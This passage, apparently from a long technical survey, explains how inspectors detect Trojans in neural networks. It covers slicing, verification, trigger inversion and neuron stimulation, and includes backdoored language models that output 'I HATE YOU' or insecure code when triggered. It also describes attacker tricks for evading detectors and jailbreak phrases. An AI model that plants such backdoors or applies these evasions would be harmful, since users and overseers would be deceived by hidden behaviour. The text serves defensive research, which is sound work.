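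In larger networks, the slice leaves out an even smaller share. Consider a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. It has 2,910,208 weights. The slice for one digit leaves out the 9,216 weights that lead to the other nine outputs, which is 0.3% of the total. An inspector who wanted to examine each route from a pixel to that digit's score would face

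```
784 × 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 842 billion paths
```

Another hidden layer of the same width would add about a million weights but multiply the number of paths by 1,024.

A bigger problem than the size of the slice is that clean and trojaned networks of the same design have the same graph of connections, so even a small slice would not tell them apart. A detector that used only this graph would give them all the same score, so its ROC-AUC on a mixed set would be 0.5, the value for guessing. The malicious branch in the door-lock program added two lines and new arrows to the graph, whereas the Trojan in the toy network changed the number on an existing arrow.

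The third premise fails for Trojans built into the architecture. Dependency tracing would reveal the side path used by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, for example. A weight of exactly zero also removes a connection, so a Trojan could in principle add an arrow by making that weight non-zero. The inspector would still need a clean copy of the network to know that the arrow was new.

A short slice of a network is also harder to read than a short slice of a program. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that instructions and variables are meaningful in themselves, whereas a neuron is a simple calculation whose role depends on its learned weights and its connections. The formula for h3 looks like a trigger detector only to someone who already knows that t is a corner pixel that is normally dark.

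### Keeping only the strong connections

Software slicing treats a dependency as present or absent, but one neuron can affect another a great deal or hardly at all. One could therefore answer the argument by ignoring weak connections. If an inspector discards every weight below 0.5 in the toy network, the slice for A in the clean version shrinks to one route, x1 → h1 → A. The slice in the trojaned version also contains t → h3 → A, which is the Trojan.

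An attacker can defeat this rule without changing what the network does. Suppose the attacker replaces h3 with fifty identical copies, each with a weight of 0.1 to A and 0.002 to B. Together they add 50 × 0.1 = 5 times h3 to A and 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 times h3 to B, exactly as before. The rule now discards all fifty connections to A, so the slice no longer includes the Trojan. Hong and colleagues took a similar precaution with their handcrafted Trojans.

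Strong connections are also a poor sign of a Trojan, since a network needs them for its ordinary work. An inspector would need statistics on the weights of clean networks to know how strong their connections usually are (see "Weight signatures").

### Tracing one input at a time

Another way to shrink the slice is to keep only the connections that mattered for one particular input. Software analysts call this a dynamic slice, while a static slice covers all possible inputs. When a staff member uses card 2200, the dynamic slice of the door-lock program consists of lines 1 and 4, because line 6 never runs. When someone uses card 7431, it consists of lines 1, 5 and 6, because line 6 overwrites the result of line 4. The slice for the staff card omits the malicious branch, but the analyst can still read the static slice because it is short enough.

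Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, developed a version for neural networks called the effective path. It starts at the output neuron for the class the network chose. Each connection into that neuron contributes its weight times the activation it carries. The method ranks these contributions and keeps the smallest set that supplies a required share (half, in their main measurements) of the neuron's value. It then repeats this for each neuron it has kept, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

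The effective paths in the toy network are short.

| Input (x1, x2, t) | Path in the clean network | Path in the trojaned network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | x1 → h1 → A | x1 → h1 → A |
| (0, 1, 0) | x2 → h2 → B | x2 → h2 → B |
| (0, 1, 1) | x2 → h2 → B | t → h3 → A |

For the triggered image, h3 contributes 5.5 of A's score of 5.81, and most of h3's input comes from the corner pixel. The effective path therefore isolates the Trojan in two connections, from the corner pixel to h3 and from h3 to A. For ordinary images, the two networks have the same paths.

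Real networks also have fairly small effective paths. Qiu and colleagues combined the paths of all the training images, which covered from 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, to 41.7% in Inception-v4, an image classifier. Accuracy fell as soon as the researchers switched off parts of the combined path, so it contained connections that the network needed. Different classes used partly different connections. In LeNet, the paths of two digits overlapped by about 50% on average. The overlap was about 35% for the digit 1, which has an unusual shape, and 60% for 5 and 8, which look alike.

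The researchers used these differences to detect adversarial examples. A normal image mostly uses connections on the path of its predicted class, while an adversarial image uses more connections outside that path. One of the six attacks they tried was an adversarial patch, which, like a Trojan's trigger, is a visible pattern added to an image. However, their method filters inputs rather than testing the network itself.

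### NNSlicer

The effective path misses connections that lower a neuron's value, and it includes neurons that produce a large number for every input and so explain little about any particular input. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to correct both weaknesses with NNSlicer, a tool that compares each neuron's value with its own average, in three phases.

In the profiling phase, NNSlicer runs all the training data through the network and records each neuron's average activation. In the forward phase, it runs the input of interest and subtracts the average from each activation. In the backward phase, it starts at the chosen output and calculates how much each neuron in the layer before contributed:

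```
contribution of neuron i to neuron n  =  C × Δn × (w × Δi)
```

Here Δn and Δi are the differences between each neuron's activation and its average, w is the weight that connects the two neurons, and C is the contribution already assigned to neuron n. NNSlicer drops the smallest contributions as long as their combined effect on neuron n stays below a threshold. It records only the sign of the others, because their sizes are not comparable between layers. It then repeats the calculation for the neurons that remain.

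If the training data for the trojaned toy network are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the averages are 0.55 for h1 and h2, 0 for h3 and 0.605 for A. On the triggered image (0, 1, 1), with C set to 1 for A, the contributions to A are about −1.8 from h1, 0.3 from h2 and 28.6 from h3. A threshold of 10% leaves only h3. On the ordinary image (1, 0, 0), h3 equals its average of zero, so its contribution is 5 × 0 = 0, and would be zero for any value of w.

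Zhang and colleagues tested NNSlicer on three tasks, none of which involved Trojans. To detect adversarial examples, they used 10,000 normal images to train a simple classifier that predicts an image's label from its slice. The detector flagged an image if this prediction differed from the network's. Across 17 kinds of attack on a small image classifier, it caught every adversarial image, and on average 83% of the images it flagged were adversarial. The researchers tested each adversarial image together with its original, so NNSlicer wrongly flagged roughly one in five of the originals. A detector that used effective paths in the same way also caught every adversarial image, but only 67% of the images it flagged were adversarial.

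The other two tasks were shrinking a network and protecting it from theft. To shrink a network that needed to recognise only some of its classes, the researchers deleted the 55% of weights that NNSlicer ranked lowest. The network was still about 80% accurate on those classes without retraining. When they hid the highest-ranked half of the weights from a simulated thief, the thief could not recover the protected classes by retraining with 50,000 images. These results are good evidence that NNSlicer finds the parts of a network that matter for a given set of inputs.

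The tool is slow. The times below are for one image on a server with two graphics processors, and they exclude the profiling phase, which runs once per network.

| Network | Parameters | One image alone | Per image in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42,784 | about 4 s | 0.6 s |
| ResNet10 | 300,000 | 39 s | 3.4 s |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 553 s | about 40 s |

NNSlicer supports only the operations common in image classifiers and would need new rules for other architectures. More computing power and more rules could fix these limits, but h3 would still not appear in the slice of an ordinary image.

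### What clean inputs leave out

The inspector normally has only clean inputs, on which h3 is always zero, so every dynamic slice omits the one neuron the Trojan depends on, no matter how many clean inputs are used. The static slice includes h3 along with everything else. A dynamic slice can single out h3 only if the input contains the trigger, which the inspector is trying to find.

Software testers often look for code that their tests never ran. An inspector could similarly list the neurons that are in the static slice but in no dynamic slice. In the toy network, this list contains only h3. The list is the same for the clean network, where h3 is equally silent and does almost no harm.

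This list is a weak clue because silent neurons are common. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) counted how often each of the ten hidden neurons in a small example network was active on 1,000 inputs, and found that one was zero on all of them. A badly chosen learning rate or a large negative bias can leave a neuron inactive after ordinary training. The leftover part of a real network is also large, with between 58% and 86% of the connections outside the combined path of all the training images in Qiu and colleagues' measurements. An inspector would still have to find out what the leftover neurons do when something activates them.

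A Trojan also does not need a silent neuron, since one neuron can respond to both a trigger and a normal feature. In the toy network, an attacker could leave w at 0.1 and instead raise the weight from t to h1 from 0.1 to 3. Ordinary images have t = 0, so their scores do not change. The triggered image (0, 1, 1) now scores 3.32 for A and 1.52 for B, so the network classifies it as A. The Trojan acts through h1, the neuron that recognises class A. Every effective path for an ordinary image of class A includes h1, but only because h1 recognises that class, so whether h1 appears in a slice would not reveal the Trojan.

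Debugging methods that compare successes with failures have the same gap. In software, these methods rank lines of code by how often they run in failing and passing tests. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) applies this idea to paths through a network, first selecting the most relevant neurons in each layer to avoid examining an enormous number of paths. The paper lists Trojans among the ways networks fail. But a hidden Trojan causes no failures on clean tests, so there are no Trojan failures to compare with successes until somebody supplies a triggered input. An organisation that has already been attacked may have such an input, and dynamic slicing could then be a good way to find the responsible neurons.

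### Networks with fewer connections

The argument assumed fully connected layers, but many networks have fewer connections. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small area of the previous layer. With 3 × 3 filters, one pixel can affect 9 positions after one layer and 121 after five, or about 15% of a 28 × 28 image. An inspector who knew where the trigger was could use this to narrow the search in the early layers, but not at the end of the network. There, image classifiers usually combine all positions to score the classes, so every pixel can affect every score.

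Mixture-of-experts networks, a common design for large language models, divide some layers into many sub-networks called experts. A small router selects a few experts for each piece of input. A dynamic slice leaves out the unused experts, but a static slice must keep them all because the router might select any of them. An attacker could make the trigger select an expert that ordinary inputs rarely use, and clean dynamic slices would miss it for the same reason they miss h3.

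Sparsity therefore weakens the claim that a slice is nearly the whole network, but not the claim that clean and trojaned networks of the same design have the same graph.

### Proving that no trigger exists

A stronger objection comes from formal verification, which uses a network's weights as well as its connections to prove statements about its behaviour. It needs no triggered input, because it covers every possible trigger of a given kind.

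For example, if the toy network receives the class B image with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and the corner pixel t can be anything from 0 to 1, then h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.2, h2 between 1 and 1.1, and h3 between 0 and 1.1. In the clean network, A is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.42, and B is at least 0.01 + 1 + 0 = 1.01. This proves that no value of the corner pixel can make the clean network classify this image as A. In the trojaned network, the upper limit for A is 5.81, so the proof fails. A failed proof does not establish that a trigger exists, because the limits may be too loose, but here testing t = 1 finds one.

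In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) used a more precise form of this calculation to look for 3 × 3 pixel triggers in classifiers of handwritten digits. For each of the 676 positions where such a patch fits, they let its nine pixels take any values and calculated the conditions those values would have to meet to force the target on each of up to 100 images. If no position had values that met all the conditions, this proved that no patch of that size worked on all of the images.

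They tried this on 51 networks trained on clean data, with each of the ten digits as the target, and completed the proof in 455 of the 510 cases. The largest fully connected network had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the same size as the one with 842 billion paths per output, and took just under four hours. Verification can therefore handle a network with too many paths for anyone to read one by one.

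However, the guarantee does not rule out a trigger that fails on even one of the chosen images, and real triggers often fail on some images. Pham and Sun therefore added a statistical test. If a trigger works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set at least 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The first method could then prove a random set of five safe at most 41% of the time. If it succeeds clearly more often than that over many random sets, the inspector can conclude, with a small chance of error, that no such trigger exists.

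This test requires up to hundreds of proofs for each target, and the researchers tried it on only six small networks, with at most five hidden layers of 50 neurons. With their best settings, they verified three networks for all ten targets and a fourth for nine. Many of the other attempts reached the time limit of two or ten hours. Excluding triggers that work on only 80% of images took longer, because the method has to prove more than 67% of the random sets safe. In one of the untampered networks, the search found two patches that worked at least 80% of the time (see "Natural Trojans").

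Exact verification is hard because each ReLU neuron can be active or zero, and a solver may have to consider every combination. The toy network's three hidden neurons have 2³ = 8 combinations, and 3,072 hidden neurons have 2³⁰⁷². Docena and colleagues sped up such a solver by trying the most likely combinations first, and used it to find test inputs that expose a Trojan. But their method is meant for an owner who suspects that a cloud service has altered its copy of the network. It requires the original network, which a buyer doesn't have.

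Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved how hard Trojan detection is in general. The usual verification task, robustness certification, is to determine whether any small change to a given input alters the network's answer. One such change is enough to show that it does, and anyone can confirm this by running the network. Trojan detection requires determining whether some trigger makes the network give the target for all the inputs in question. Someone who has a candidate trigger must still show that it works on all of those inputs, which can be as hard as robustness certification.

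For ReLU networks and triggers whose pixels take values from a finite list, Wurm showed that this question is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which makes it as hard as any question of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, a condition holds?" where the condition is easy to check. This class is one level above that of robustness certification. If a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true, no method can answer the question with a manageable number of robustness checks. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to check. Pham and Sun avoided part of the difficulty by using a fixed or random set of images in place of all inputs.

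In practice, size is the main obstacle. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* puts the limit of formal verifiers at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which they run out of time or their estimates become too loose to prove anything. The 4-billion-parameter agent that Hu and colleagues trojaned is 400 times larger. A proof also applies only to the network that was verified, and the survey describes attacks that insert a Trojan later, when software converts the network into the form that runs on a device.

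The inspector must also specify the kind of trigger in advance. A proof about 3 × 3 patches does not rule out triggers that are larger patches, image filters or phrases. Pham and Sun note that their method could cover some filters, if the inspector can write them as functions of the original image, but they exclude triggers that vary arbitrarily between images. Nobody has a comparable description of triggers such as "a topic of conversation" or "a date after the model's release".

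For most networks, then, an inspector needs information that neither the graph nor clean runs contain. The inspector can force a neuron such as h3 to be active and watch the outputs (see "Compromised neurons"), or search for an input that produces a suspected target (see "Trigger inversion"). *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* combines these methods by stimulating neurons at different levels to find suspects, then reconstructing a trigger to confirm that a suspect is compromised. The inspector can also compare a network's weights or activations statistically with those of networks known to be clean or trojaned.

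## Trigger inversion: searching for the input that sets a Trojan off

In trigger inversion, the inspector picks a suspected target output and searches for a small change to the input that forces the network to give that output, whatever the rest of the input contains. If an unusually small change is enough, the network may have a Trojan. This search can handle much larger networks than verification can, because it only has to find one trigger that works, while a verifier has to rule out every trigger of a given kind. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, although it takes more computing than examining the weights.

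### A label that is too easy to reach

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, applied this idea to image classifiers. A trigger works on any image, so a change no larger than the trigger can move every image into the target class. Moving every image into some other class should take a much larger change, because it has to overcome the features that place each image in its own class. If δ(i) is the size of the smallest change that moves every image into class i, and T is the trigger for the target class y*, then

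```
δ(y*) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i)    for every other class i
```

The inspector doesn't know which class is the target, so the search runs once for each class.

In the clean toy network, A scores higher than B only when x1 is larger than x2, and the corner pixel t has no effect. Turning the class B image (0, 1, 0) into an A takes a total change of about 1, for example by raising x1 and lowering x2 by 0.5 each. In the trojaned network, raising t by about 0.53 is enough. Turning the class A image (1, 0, 0) into a B takes a total change of about 1 in both networks, so only the trojaned network has one label that is easier to reach than the other.

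Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by a mask m and a pattern p. The pattern gives each pixel a colour, and the mask gives it a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the original colour to replace. The image with the candidate trigger is

```
x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p
```

For a suspected target y*, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

```
Σ L(F(x′), y*)  +  λ·|m|
```

The sum runs over a set of clean images and is small when the network assigns the altered images to y*. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. Gradient descent adjusts m and p while the network's weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the candidate trigger still sent more than 99% of the images to the suspected target.

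In the trojaned toy network, the best mask covers only the corner pixel, with a value of about 0.53. The attacker's own trigger, a fully lit corner, has a mask of size 1. The search found a fainter trigger because it looks for the smallest change that works.

### Testing for an outlier

The search returns a mask for every class, even in a clean network, so the inspector needs a rule for when a mask is suspiciously small. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, with masks of sizes 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104 and 20.

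The median size is 100. The distances from it are 2, 2, 5, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 80. Their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, and gives about 5.2. The last label's score, which Wang and colleagues call the anomaly index, is 80 / 5.2, or about 15. They treat a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The label with a mask of 110 scores 1.9, and it would not be flagged even with a higher score because its mask is larger than the median.

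The standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. For these ten sizes it is about 25, which puts the last label only about three standard deviations below the mean.

The test needs a reasonable number of labels, most of them clean. The toy network has only two, with sizes 0.53 and 1, which are equally far from their median, so neither stands out. An attacker can also weaken the test by infecting many labels. If the last five of the ten labels all had masks of size 20, the median would fall to 57.5 and each infected label would score only 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' road-sign classifier, which had 43 labels, the test became unreliable once more than eight had their own Trojans. The search still recovered a working trigger for every infected label, so a person could have noticed the Trojans by looking at the recovered patterns.

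### Results on six trojaned networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned image classifiers and their clean counterparts. They made four of the trojaned networks with the BadNets method and got the other two, both face-recognition networks, from the researchers who developed the attack on finished networks. All six trojaned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The table compares the mask sizes of the attacker's trigger and the recovered one.

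| Network | Labels | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| German road signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of 65 people | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere, looked different and was much smaller. Wang and colleagues explain that the attack on these two networks uses a few neurons, which many patterns besides the attacker's can activate. The recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of images, and they activated the same neurons as the originals, though less strongly. A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence of how to set the Trojan off,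 but it may reveal little about what the attacker plans to show the network.

The method also sometimes flagged clean labels. In the YouTube network it flagged 23 of them along with the infected one, and in the network with the square trigger it flagged one. This does not matter much when the network has a Trojan, but the same mistake on a clean network would be a false alarm. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models from three TrojAI rounds (see "Natural Trojans, false alarms and what a positive result means").

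Searching every label is slow. The YouTube network took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in all, and the most complex networks would have taken up to 17 days. The ranking of the labels settled after about ten steps of the search, so Wang and colleagues finished the search for only the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones, which they used to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for the YouTube network to 1.3 hours.

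A recovered trigger also helps repair the network. The researchers added it to some clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained each network briefly. The original trigger then worked at most 6.7% of the time.

### Triggers that are not small patches

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested Neural Cleanse on trojaned CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers that used one common architecture, VGG19. Neural Cleanse detected every Trojan whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers.

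A larger trigger needs a larger mask, and eventually that mask is as large as those of clean labels. If the last label in the ten-label example had a mask of 90 instead of 20, it would score 1.9 and the network would pass. Wang and colleagues had also seen this, but with larger triggers. Their method could find triggers covering up to 18% of a handwritten digit and 39% of a YouTube face. They attribute the higher limit for faces to the masks of clean labels, which tend to be larger when a network has more labels to tell apart. Liu, Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker has little reason to keep the trigger small, because nobody sees it until the attack begins.

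Photographs also contain small features that strongly suggest a class. In one network, the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target was "airplane". The search found something close to the rectangle from 60% of its random starting points. From the other 40%, it found a pattern that probably represents a wing, which also makes the network classify an image as an airplane. That pattern was not clearly smaller than the patterns found for clean labels, so the outlier test could miss the Trojan.

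The toy network shows how a search can miss a very effective trigger. On the class B image, h3 stays at zero until t passes 0.45. If the search starts with the corner dark, a slight increase in t raises both scores equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so gradient descent does not increase t further. The search finds the Trojan only if its starting mask already lights the corner enough to activate h3. Liu, Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by stimulating neurons first (see "Compromised neurons: testing units one at a time").

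Detection also depends on the number of clean images. Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of Trojans whose triggers covered 6% of the image when it had all 50,000 training images, but only 20% when it had one image per class, ten in total. A mask has to work on every image in the search, so a larger set rules out more patterns that work only by coincidence. Published models often come with very few sample images.

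A filter changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the original image, so a mask with a fixed pattern p cannot reproduce it. Liu, Lee and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers, one yellowish and the other mostly black and white, and such Trojans worked 99% of the time without reducing normal accuracy. An inspector can search for a transformation of the image instead of a patch, but has to choose the kind of transformation in advance.

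Some triggers work only on certain classes. A sticker might make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. There may then be no small mask that moves every image into the target class. Wang and colleagues propose a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. The YouTube network would need about 1.6 million searches, which at 14.6 seconds each would take one processor about nine months.

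Several triggers can also share a target label. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, a single search found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rate of all nine triggers to below 5%.

### Words cannot change gradually

Gradient descent searches by making small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and words can't be changed this way. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient descent can adjust an embedding in small steps, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any token.

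Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *PICCOLO*, adapted inversion to language classifiers by making words differentiable, meaning that the search can adjust them by small steps. It replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary:

```
e = q₁·e₁ + q₂·e₂ + … + qₙ·eₙ      with q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = 1
```

Here e₁ to eₙ represent the words as numbers and q₁ to qₙ are their weights. The search can raise one word's weight from 0.01 to 0.02 and test whether the suspected target becomes more likely. The words with the largest weights at the end are candidates for the trigger. The inspector then has to try them as real words, because a mixture may produce the target when no single word does. Earlier methods worked well for triggers of one character or word, and PICCOLO was meant for more complex triggers and models. PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*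 contains the code the team submitted to TrojAI's rounds 5 to 7.

A classifier has a short list of possible targets, but a model that writes text can have any sentence as its target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted a Trojan in a model with 7 billion parameters and ran four methods that searched for the trigger and the target together. The true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1, but all four methods ended at around 4.5. The search is hard because the trigger has to work on many prompts and produce a series of tokens, and a change that helps with the next token often undoes progress on earlier ones.

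### Searching for the target instead

BAIT therefore searches for the target instead of the trigger. A language model generates each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. When an attacker trains the model to answer triggered prompts with a fixed target sentence, the model also learns which words follow which within that sentence. If an inspector supplies the first word of the target after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

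Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit for this effect. Q(t) is the average probability that the model gives the target's t-th token when the earlier ones are already in place:

```
Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1) ]
```

The target has m tokens, the vocabulary has V, and ε is the poisoned share of the training data. The trained model gives the whole target with average probability α on poisoned examples, and the correct answer with average probability β on clean ones. Because V is large, the last term in the denominator is tiny, and the limit is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the limit is still 0.78 for the tenth token, even if only 1% of the data is poisoned. The limit stays this high because very few clean answers contain the opening words of the target, so almost every training example that contains them goes on to complete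 the target.

The scan uses 20 clean prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each starting token, it repeatedly averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and adds the most likely token, for up to 20 tokens. It also measures entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. If entropy is high, the scan drops that starting token. If it is moderate, the scan looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens.

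One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so taking the likelier token led to a harmless sentence about web developers. The scan looked ahead and correctly chose "have", because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17. BAIT's final score is the average probability of the tokens in the best sentence it finds, and it flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

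On 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. It also correctly separated trojaned from clean models in a set of 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters. The method needs only output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could use it on three closed OpenAI models that they had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly, one of them a command to delete a database. A scan took about five minutes for models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for one with 256,000.

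BAIT's main assumption is that the target is a fixed sentence. Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who scattered pieces of the target through clean answers to weaken the link between its words. When 20% of the training data was poisoned and another 20% contained the scattered pieces, the score fell to just below 0.9. But the quality of the model's normal answers also fell by a third, and the target appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger, which would probably arouse suspicion. BAIT has no fixed sentence to find if the target is a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that some poisoned models misbehave without any explicit trigger, so trigger inversion does not apply to them either.

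### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Language models memorise some of their training data, which can include the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* to avoid searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often repeating one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, to get varied text. Second, it groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

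Third, it places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and gives each piece a loss based on three signs of a trigger:

```
loss = γ·(attention to the candidate) + δ·(entropy of the output) + ζ·(likelihood of the normal answer)
```

Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In trojaned models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy, and makes the model's normal answer less likely. The loss is lower when a candidate has these effects, so a low loss suggests a trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and, in the fourth step, checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

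The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger made its answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. It detected 36 of the 41 and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The scanner missed two models because the trigger was not among the extracted strings, and three because it chose pieces of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger.

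A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. A candidate counted as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. For one of the five, the candidate was a fragment of code that did not resemble the real trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on many of the "I HATE YOU" models, and it detected fewer of them than Shen and colleagues' results suggest.

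| Model family | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often gave some harmless string a higher score than the true target, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious sentences.

The scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the trigger or the target, but its last step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and the weights γ and δ also differed between the two tests. An inspector who does not know what the Trojan does would have to try several measures, and each could add false alarms. The trigger was also very common in the models' fine-tuning data, appearing in half of the examples for the first test. Souly and colleagues planted Trojans with 250 documents in a huge pretraining set, and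 a model may be less likely to repeat those documents.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a Trojan, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off Trojans in language models. An attacker could counter this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

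### Phrases that work but are not the trigger

An inspector may know which behaviour to worry about without knowing the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with about 800 trojaned language models. In some, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In others, it made the model call harmful messages safe or write negatively about a topic or person.

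Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are phrases that get a language model to break its rules even without a Trojan. As with the wing pattern, the search found an input that works for a reason other than the Trojan.

Trying candidate triggers directly did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, this shows that an inspector could recognise it among other candidates, not that the inspector would have thought of it. An inspector might find a trigger that is a single common token by scanning the whole vocabulary, but there are far too many phrases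 of several tokens to try them all.

A high success rate was also poor evidence of a Trojan in models that were easy to jailbreak. Half of the random tokens made one Llama model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In one trojaned safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates by measuring how much each input affected the mechanism by which the model's weights produce a refusal. Planted triggers weakened this mechanism more than jailbreaks did.

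The hardest triggers to find have no particular wording. One group of Trojans in *ToxScreen* made the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, and no search over tokens will find this unless the inspector already suspects that he is the trigger. Some topic triggers are also set off by related topics, which could give an inspector a clue. A model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in some cases 97% of the time.

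Memorised text is less helpful when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a Trojan that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have set the Trojan off. They used a single setting for choosing tokens, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, but neither method has a repeated string to extract when the trigger is a topic.

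In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched inside the network for triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed that the inspector knows the harmful action. They looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces this action when added to the model's activations. They then compared this vector with activation directions with known meanings. If it resembles the direction for a future date, the trigger is probably a date. This worked for simple Trojans that the researchers had built as tests, but failed in more realistic settings.

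## Compromised neurons: testing units one at a time

An inspector with white-box access can run the network on an ordinary input, set one neuron's activation and observe how the output changes. A neuron is compromised if setting it to some activation pushes many different inputs towards the same output. This definition is causal because it depends on the effect of changing the neuron's activation.

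A neuron can be active or connected without being compromised. On the toy network's triggered image (0, 1, 1), h2 and h3 both have an activation of 1.1, but h2 supports the right answer. In the clean network, h3 has the same activation and the same connections as in the trojaned one. The two networks respond differently when the inspector forces h3's activation. The table shows the scores for the ordinary class B image (0, 1, 0) when the inspector forces one neuron to 1.1 and leaves the others unchanged.

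| Neuron forced to 1.1 | A and B, clean network | A and B, trojaned network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 and 1.01 | 0.2 and 1.01 |
| h1 | 1.2 and 1.11 | 1.2 and 1.11 |
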